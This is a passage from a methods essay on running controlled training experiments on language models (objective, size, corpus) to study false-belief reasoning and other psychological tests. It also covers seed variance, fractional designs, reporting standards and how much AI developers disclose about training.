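Repeating this with large models would be too expensive, so they instead took a finished model, randomly reset its top layer and continued training, 80 times for each setting. They used Qwen2.5 models and a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5B models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above, while the 1.5B models all scored about 25% or more. This evidence is weaker because the runs share nearly all of their pretraining. The split also reflects the test format more than reasoning, because the models near 0% failed to produce a valid option.

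Nobody knows whether false-belief reasoning behaves like this, since the late improvement in OLMo 2 comes from a single main run at each size. If false-belief reasoning does, three seeds are far too few near the threshold. When half of all runs succeed, three runs have a 25% chance of all succeeding or all failing, so a quarter of the combinations would look stable when they aren't. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 42 runs per condition, more than the design's 27 per corpus.

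Running ten seeds for each of the 12 combinations of objective and corpus at 150M would use only 6% of the study's compute. These runs would show whether the scores form one group or two, at least at that size. Training loss can't replace this check, because in the Qwen experiment the loss formed a single smooth group while the MMLU scores did not.

### Training only some of the combinations

A fractional design leaves out combinations in a balanced way. Suppose the researcher drops the mixed objective and the middle size, and treats fiction and code as separate factors. Four factors with two levels each make 16 combinations, and these eight are enough to estimate the four average effects:

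| Objective | Parameters | Fiction | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 150 million | no | no |
| Next-token | 150 million | yes | yes |
| Next-token | 1 billion | no | yes |
| Next-token | 1 billion | yes | no |
| Masked | 150 million | no | yes |
| Masked | 150 million | yes | no |
| Masked | 1 billion | no | no |
| Masked | 1 billion | yes | yes |

Each level of one factor appears equally often with each level of the others. With three seeds, the 24 runs take about 1,000 hours, 29% of the full design, and the standard error of each average effect is 0.82 points.

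A fractional design makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Here, the small next-token models and the large masked models always have both fiction and code added to their training text or neither, while the other models have exactly one. If the first group scores higher than the second, the reason could be an interaction between objective and size or one between fiction and code, and the data can't show which. Fractional designs work well when interactions are small, but in language models they often aren't, as the joint effect of size and text on false-belief scores suggests. A fractional design is therefore best used to decide which factors to study in full.

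### Branching from one checkpoint

The researcher can also share most of the training between runs. To choose mathematics data for OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues took a 7B model at the end of its main pretraining and briefly trained copies of it on different mixtures of mathematics and web text, lowering the learning rate to zero. The 19 runs, which they call microanneals, used 130 billion tokens in total. By the formula, that is about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, almost the same as for the 108 small runs, but the 7B model scores well above the floor on many tests.

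The effects were large. One set of 11 million mathematics problems had solutions written as computer code. The model solved 28.5% of a sample of 200 GSM8K questions before training on a version of this set, and 25.0% afterwards. It solved 65.5% after training on a version in which a language model had rewritten the solutions as ordinary explanations. The standard error is about 3 points, so the gap between the two versions is real, but the differences of 2 or 3 points between some of the other mixtures could be chance.

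A study that branches from a checkpoint needs a control branch that continues on ordinary text. Walsh and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate on the original mixture alone raised the MMLU score from 59.8% to 61.8%. Their table of microanneals compares each branch with the checkpoint rather than with a control, so a gain of 1 or 2 points on MMLU there may be unrelated to the mathematical text being tested.

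Branching measures the effect of text added late, after a model has already trained on trillions of other tokens. The same text could have quite a different effect early in training, since Shinnick and colleagues found that the same abstract training helped at the start of pretraining but not at the end. All the branches also start from the same checkpoint, so the variation between their seeds understates how much complete training runs would vary. Branching can't vary model size without a second checkpoint, and it can only test a late change of objective.

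### Easier tests and smaller models

If small models fail a test, an easier version may still show differences between them. The researcher could ask where the book is now before asking where Sean thinks it is, or score the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. Magnusson and colleagues found that scoring probability helped a lot on two programming benchmarks. Accuracy in their small models was useless for predicting which corpus would give the best 1B model, but the probability of the correct answer predicted the better of two corpora about 80% of the time. Scoring probability did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

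An easier test may not measure the same ability. In the small models, the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, predicted which corpus was better about as well as any other score. But that total can rise simply because a model has learned a subject's vocabulary. If training on fiction made both "box" and "basket" more probable after a story, that would be evidence of familiarity with stories, but not of tracking beliefs. The difference in log-odds between the false-belief and true-belief versions avoids this problem, but it works only if the models are at least slightly sensitive to what the character saw.

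Small models can also serve as proxies for larger ones. DataDecide includes models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 training tokens per parameter. Magnusson and colleagues compared all 300 pairs of corpora. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that gave better models at 150 million parameters also gave better models at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training a 150M model takes about 2% of the compute needed for a 1B model. None of the eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes gave better predictions for the same compute.

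An 80% success rate is good for choosing a corpus, especially since many of the mistakes probably involve corpora that are nearly equal. But the rate varies a lot between tests. Very small models were enough to predict results on the easier half of ARC, while results on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, were hard to predict at every size. SocialIQA is the closest of the ten benchmarks to a test of social reasoning, so the 80% average may be too high for psychological tests.

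A more basic objection to proxies is that ranking corpora with a small model assumes the ranking will hold for a large one, but a study of all three factors is meant partly to test whether the effect of a corpus changes with model size. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves of two corpora cross as models grew, although they could not always tell a real crossing from noise. Proxies are therefore better for choosing the four corpora than for replacing the large runs.

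### Tuning each combination fairly

Models of different sizes, as well as different objectives, need equally careful tuning, because the best learning rate also depends on model size. Magnusson and colleagues used a published rule to set the learning rate and the number of sequences per update for each size, so the learning rate falls from 0.0042 at 150 million parameters to 0.0021 at 1 billion. In OLMo 2, by contrast, the 13B model used three times the peak learning rate of the 7B model and twice as many sequences per update, so even these two differ in more than size and amount of text.

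This may matter less than it seems. Walsh and colleagues found that final performance hardly depended on the learning rate over the range they tried, as long as the rate fell properly by the end of training. But they tested only next-token models, and cost kept them from trying a wider range.

Trying the same number of learning rates for every objective adds only about 6% to the study's compute. Testing five rates for each of the 12 combinations of objective and corpus at 150 million parameters takes 60 runs and adds about 3%. Testing three rates for each objective at 400 million parameters, on one corpus, adds another 3% and shows whether the best rate changes with model size. The researcher should choose the settings by their loss on held-out text, comparing losses only within an objective. Choosing them by the psychological test would favour settings that scored well on it by chance.

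### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study with three factors offers many ways to find something. The standard analysis describes the score of a run with objective o, size s and corpus c as

y = μ + O + S + C + OS + OC + SC + OSC + ε

where μ is the overall average, O, S and C are the separate effects of the three factors, the paired letters are interactions of two factors, OSC is the interaction of all three, and ε is the noise between seeds. That makes seven effects to test. If none of them were real, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 30%. With 13 separate tasks, as in CogBattery, there would be 91 tests and four or five false alarms on average.

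Before the first full run, the researcher should write down the main outcome and the few comparisons that matter, for example "fiction raises the log-odds difference on false-belief passages, and raises it more at 1 billion parameters than at 400 million". The researcher also has to specify the scale of the outcome, because an interaction that appears in accuracy can disappear in log-odds. The plan should also cover the case where scores split into two groups, because the share of successful runs is then a better outcome than the average score.

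The study also needs a rule for failed runs. A reasonable one is to repeat any run whose loss jumps and doesn't recover within a set number of steps, whatever its test score, and to report results with and without the original run.

Before training, the researcher can run the planned analysis on simulated scores, with σ estimated from PolyPythias and effects of a plausible size. If the analysis misses the effects most of the time, the researcher can still drop a corpus and add seeds before using 3,500 hours on training.

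### The minimum to report

Readers can judge a study of training factors only if it reports at least the following:

- For every run, the objective, the number of parameters (with and without the token tables), the tokens seen, the distinct tokens, the share of each kind of text and the seed.
- What the compared models had in common (tokens, compute or loss) and what else changed along with each factor, such as the attention pattern or the number of layers.
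- The settings tried for each objective, and how the researcher chose among them.
- The score of every run, including failed ones, next to the chance level and the scores on control items.
- The planned comparisons with their standard errors, and the interactions even if they are not significant.
- The result of searching each corpus for the test items, and the scores before and after equal practice with the test format.
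- Any departure from the plan, with the reason for it.
- The total compute by the formula and the hours actually used, so that the next researcher can budget better.

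## Why such studies are rare

Cost only partly explains why such studies are rare. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million, including $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trial runs to find good settings such as the learning rate) and $2 million for the final pretraining run. The searches cost about 14 times the higher estimate for the 108 small runs in the previous section. A company with that budget could pay for a small factorial study, so developers must have other reasons for not publishing one.

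### What developers disclose

IBM gave those figures to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they reveal. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored the flagship models of 13 companies, as of May 2025, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These are the results that matter most for a study of training factors:

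| Information | Companies that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Basic properties, including model size | 6 of 13 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Share of each kind of text | 1 or 2 |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 |
| Code for training the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |

The first and third rows are calculated from the scores for groups of indicators. About half the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

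The five companies that disclosed the amount of training data (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) also disclosed model size. A regression on both features, like the one for the false-belief task, could therefore include only five of the 13 flagship models without guesswork. If the regression also included the composition of the data, only one or two models would remain.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and replaced more than half of them, and only seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

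Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may hide compute figures because they see computing power as a competitive advantage. But IBM met all 34 indicators about the resources used to build a model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none, so companies have some choice. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure. It sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies were generally more open.

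Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) doesn't solve the problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some models, including Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus, are fully open, with public weights, data and training code, but the most widely used models are not.

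### What wrong compute figures do to a regression

When developers don't publish a figure, researchers have to estimate it. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) reports that most compute figures for notable models are indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and that these can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

Public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models seem to have typically been too high. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. In an earlier correction, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

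If every estimate were too high by the same factor, a regression on the logarithm of compute would still find the right slope. The trouble comes when only some are too high. These scores are invented:

| Model | True compute | Estimated compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 10²³ | 10²³ | 40% |
| Open B | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 50% |
| Closed A | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 60% |
| Closed B | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 70% |

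The true gain is 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but a line fitted to the estimates rises by only 7. Adding a term for closed models brings the slope back to 10, but then the closed models appear to score 10 points lower than expected for their compute. If their developers had better data, this error would hide some or all of the benefit of that data.

Random errors also flatten the slope. The fraction of the true slope that remains is, on average,

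σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₑ²)

where σₓ is the standard deviation of the true values of log compute and σₑ is that of the errors. Suppose that a factor of 30 is two standard deviations of error, which makes σₑ about 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a factor of ten. If σₓ is 1, a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.5. Among models of more similar size, with σₓ at 0.5, it appears as 3.1. The regression then gives some of the missing credit to other features that rise with compute, such as training on human feedback. CogBench had to guess the sizes of its six closed models, so errors like these could affect its other coefficients too.

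Kaplan's statement isn't enough to correct such a regression, because it gives an upper limit for most of the year's models rather than a figure for each one. The limit also covers post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Even an exact figure for pretraining compute wouldn't separate size from data. By the usual formula, 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, or one with 1.7 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

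### New figures on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan says that labs rarely share this kind of data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". This is evidence that competition discourages disclosure.

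It is hard to tell why a language model improved without knowing what changed in its training, as OpenAI's figures show. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This means perplexity is falling by about 14% a year instead of 2%. Larger models, more text, better text or better training methods could all have contributed. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more code might have lowered it without improving the prediction of stories.

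### Why developers' own experiments don't fill the gap

Developers run many experiments on training. The IBM budget is one sign of this, and Walsh and colleagues used short runs to choose mathematics data for OLMo 2. But a developer needs a training recipe that works, and doesn't need to know how much each part contributes. If a new corpus and a new learning rate together raise the scores, the developer can keep both without testing them separately. A factorial study would use much of its compute to test combinations that nobody intends to release.

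Developers also choose outcomes that matter to their customers. Walsh and colleagues scored their short runs on school mathematics and exam questions, not on false-belief stories. That choice is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but it means that even a well-controlled experiment may provide no evidence about the abilities psychologists study.

Developers publish test results selectively. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. It is harder to show that companies also publish their training experiments selectively, because outsiders can't count unpublished experiments, and only IBM and Writer disclosed their total compute use, including experiments. Companies probably keep their most useful results to themselves, since those would help competitors most, but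 this is an inference.

### What psychologists can and can't do

Psychologists have the tests and the human data, but usually work with models that someone else has trained. This may be because they can't afford pretraining, but that is an inference, since nobody appears to have surveyed their access to computing. The published work fits this explanation fairly well. Researchers who study reading times and grammar have trained many small models, because small models can do those tasks. Those who study false beliefs need much larger models to get above chance, and have mostly tested released ones.

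Money can't be the only obstacle here either, since nobody has published the cheap version of the study, which would train small models with several objectives on several corpora and use reading times as the outcome. Pretraining also takes engineering skills that psychology departments don't usually teach, and Liu and colleagues note that controlled experiments take development time as well as compute. A psychologist and an engineer could do the study together, but the engineer might get more credit for building a better model than for carefully studying why an existing one works.

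Testing closed models is easier, but the results may not be repeatable. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 used in the original false-belief experiment, so nobody can try reworded passages on it or check whether it would score 74.5% again. Because the researchers had published their passages and the answers of individual participants, Trott and colleagues could still repeat the analysis with 41 open models. A downloaded model can be tested again as long as someone keeps a copy.

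### Do we need controlled training?

Some researchers get useful answers by predicting scores from released models. This worked fairly well for Liu and colleagues, who later trained small models and found that the results largely matched their regression's estimate of how much code to include in the training data.

However, such predictions are reliable only for models that resemble earlier ones. If every developer who added code to the training data also removed low-quality web pages, a regression could predict the score of a new model with both changes, but not of a model with only one. Researchers also can't assume that a pattern found on one test will hold on another. In Liu and colleagues' data, scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, seemed to fall and then rise again with scale, unlike scores on most other benchmarks.

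The case for controlled training is strongest for claims about human learning. Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from hearing people talk about them. Trott and colleagues note that not all the evidence linking language to this ability in people is causal. It would be wrong to deprive children of such talk for an experiment, but a researcher can remove it from a model's training text. Released models can't be used for this experiment, because their developers trained them all on text full of descriptions of what people think and want.

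Still, Trott and colleagues answered part of the question without training any models. They found that people, like models, are more likely to expect a false belief when a passage ends with "thinks" than when it describes an action. The size of this effect in people was well within the range of the 41 models, but people were more sensitive than any model to what the character had seen. The researchers conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain the verb's effect on people, but can't yet explain all of people's sensitivity to what others know.

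This is a good use of released models because it requires a varied sample but doesn't require knowing why the models differ. But it shows only that language could be enough to produce the effect of the verb, not that children acquire the effect this way. The models were also trained on far more words than any child hears. To find out whether a child's amount of language is enough, researchers would need to train models on that amount.

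### Two doubts about controlled studies

Even a perfect experiment explains only a test score if the test doesn't measure the ability it is named after. This worry is reasonable, because response bias accounts for most of the variation in models' answers to some questionnaires. The 13B OLMo 2 model also improved on false-belief passages while still giving wrong answers about who had put the object in its first location. Trott and colleagues describe considerable debate over whether the false-belief task is valid for language models. Psychologists have also criticised it as a test of people, though they still use it widely.

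Controlled training can help to check what a test measures. A researcher could remove all stories about mistaken beliefs from one copy of a corpus and an equal number of other stories from another, then train a model on each. If the first model does worse than the second on several differently worded belief tests, but equally well on questions about where an object is, this is evidence that the belief tests share something that the control questions lack. If it does worse on only one of the belief tests, the removed stories probably taught the format of that test. Released models can't provide this evidence because nobody knows exactly which stories are missing from each one's training data.

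Results from small models also may not hold for the most advanced ones. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 800,000 times as much compute as training the largest models in the 108-run design, and part of that compute goes into reinforcement learning, which the small models don't undergo. Effects can appear, disappear or reverse over a much smaller range. On the false-belief task, for instance, a researcher who tested only models of up to 1 billion parameters would have concluded that more text doesn't help.

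Developers rely on small experiments because they can't try every recipe at full size. The DataDecide suite gives some support for this practice, but only across about a 50-fold increase in compute, and results on its test of social reasoning were hard to predict. A factorial study can show whether an effect is growing, shrinking or steady across the sizes it includes. It would be reasonable to expect a steady effect to continue at the next size up, but much less reasonable to expect it at 800,000 times the compute.

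The most advanced models are the wrong comparison for many questions about people. The amount of language a child receives is closer to 100 million words than to the trillions used to train those models. A small corpus is therefore an advantage when researchers study what a child could learn from language, but they have to find a test that the resulting model can do.

### What the open suites cover

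Open model suites let researchers study some pairs of factors without training new models. The last column shows which psychological outcomes they appear to have tested so far.

| Factors varied together | Models | Psychological outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Size and number of training tokens | Pythia, OLMo 2 | False beliefs, reading times, similarity to child development |
| Objective and size | Ettin | Gender bias in pronouns |
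| Data composition and size | DataDecide | None |
| Objective and data composition | None | None |
| All three | None | None |

Each of these suites has limits. In DataDecide, every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text. In Ettin, the attention pattern changes with the objective. Neither includes a model large enough to do well on the usual false-belief passages. PolyPythias repeats training runs with different seeds, which most suites do not, but only for models of up to 410 million parameters.

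Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the most progress in separating out the effects of later training. The cross-tuning study of cognitive biases and Zhang, Neubig and Yue's artificial-world study each varied both pretraining and later training, but neither varied model size separately.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect of training on a particular kind of text, such as fiction, depends on the pretraining objective. It might, because a later sentence in a story often reveals what a character believed earlier. A masked model can use that sentence to fill in a hidden word that comes before it, but a next-token model can't. Fiction might therefore teach the two models different things about beliefs. Testing this would require only four combinations at each model size (two objectives, each with and without fiction), but the models would have to be large enough for the test.

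There also seems to be no matched test of how the pretraining objective affects later reinforcement learning on psychological tasks. A researcher could pretrain one model on next-token prediction and another on diffusion, using the same text, then reward both for correct answers to the same problems. If both still did worse when the correct answer was improbable text, next-token pretraining could not be the only cause of this weakness, which McCoy and colleagues found in o1.
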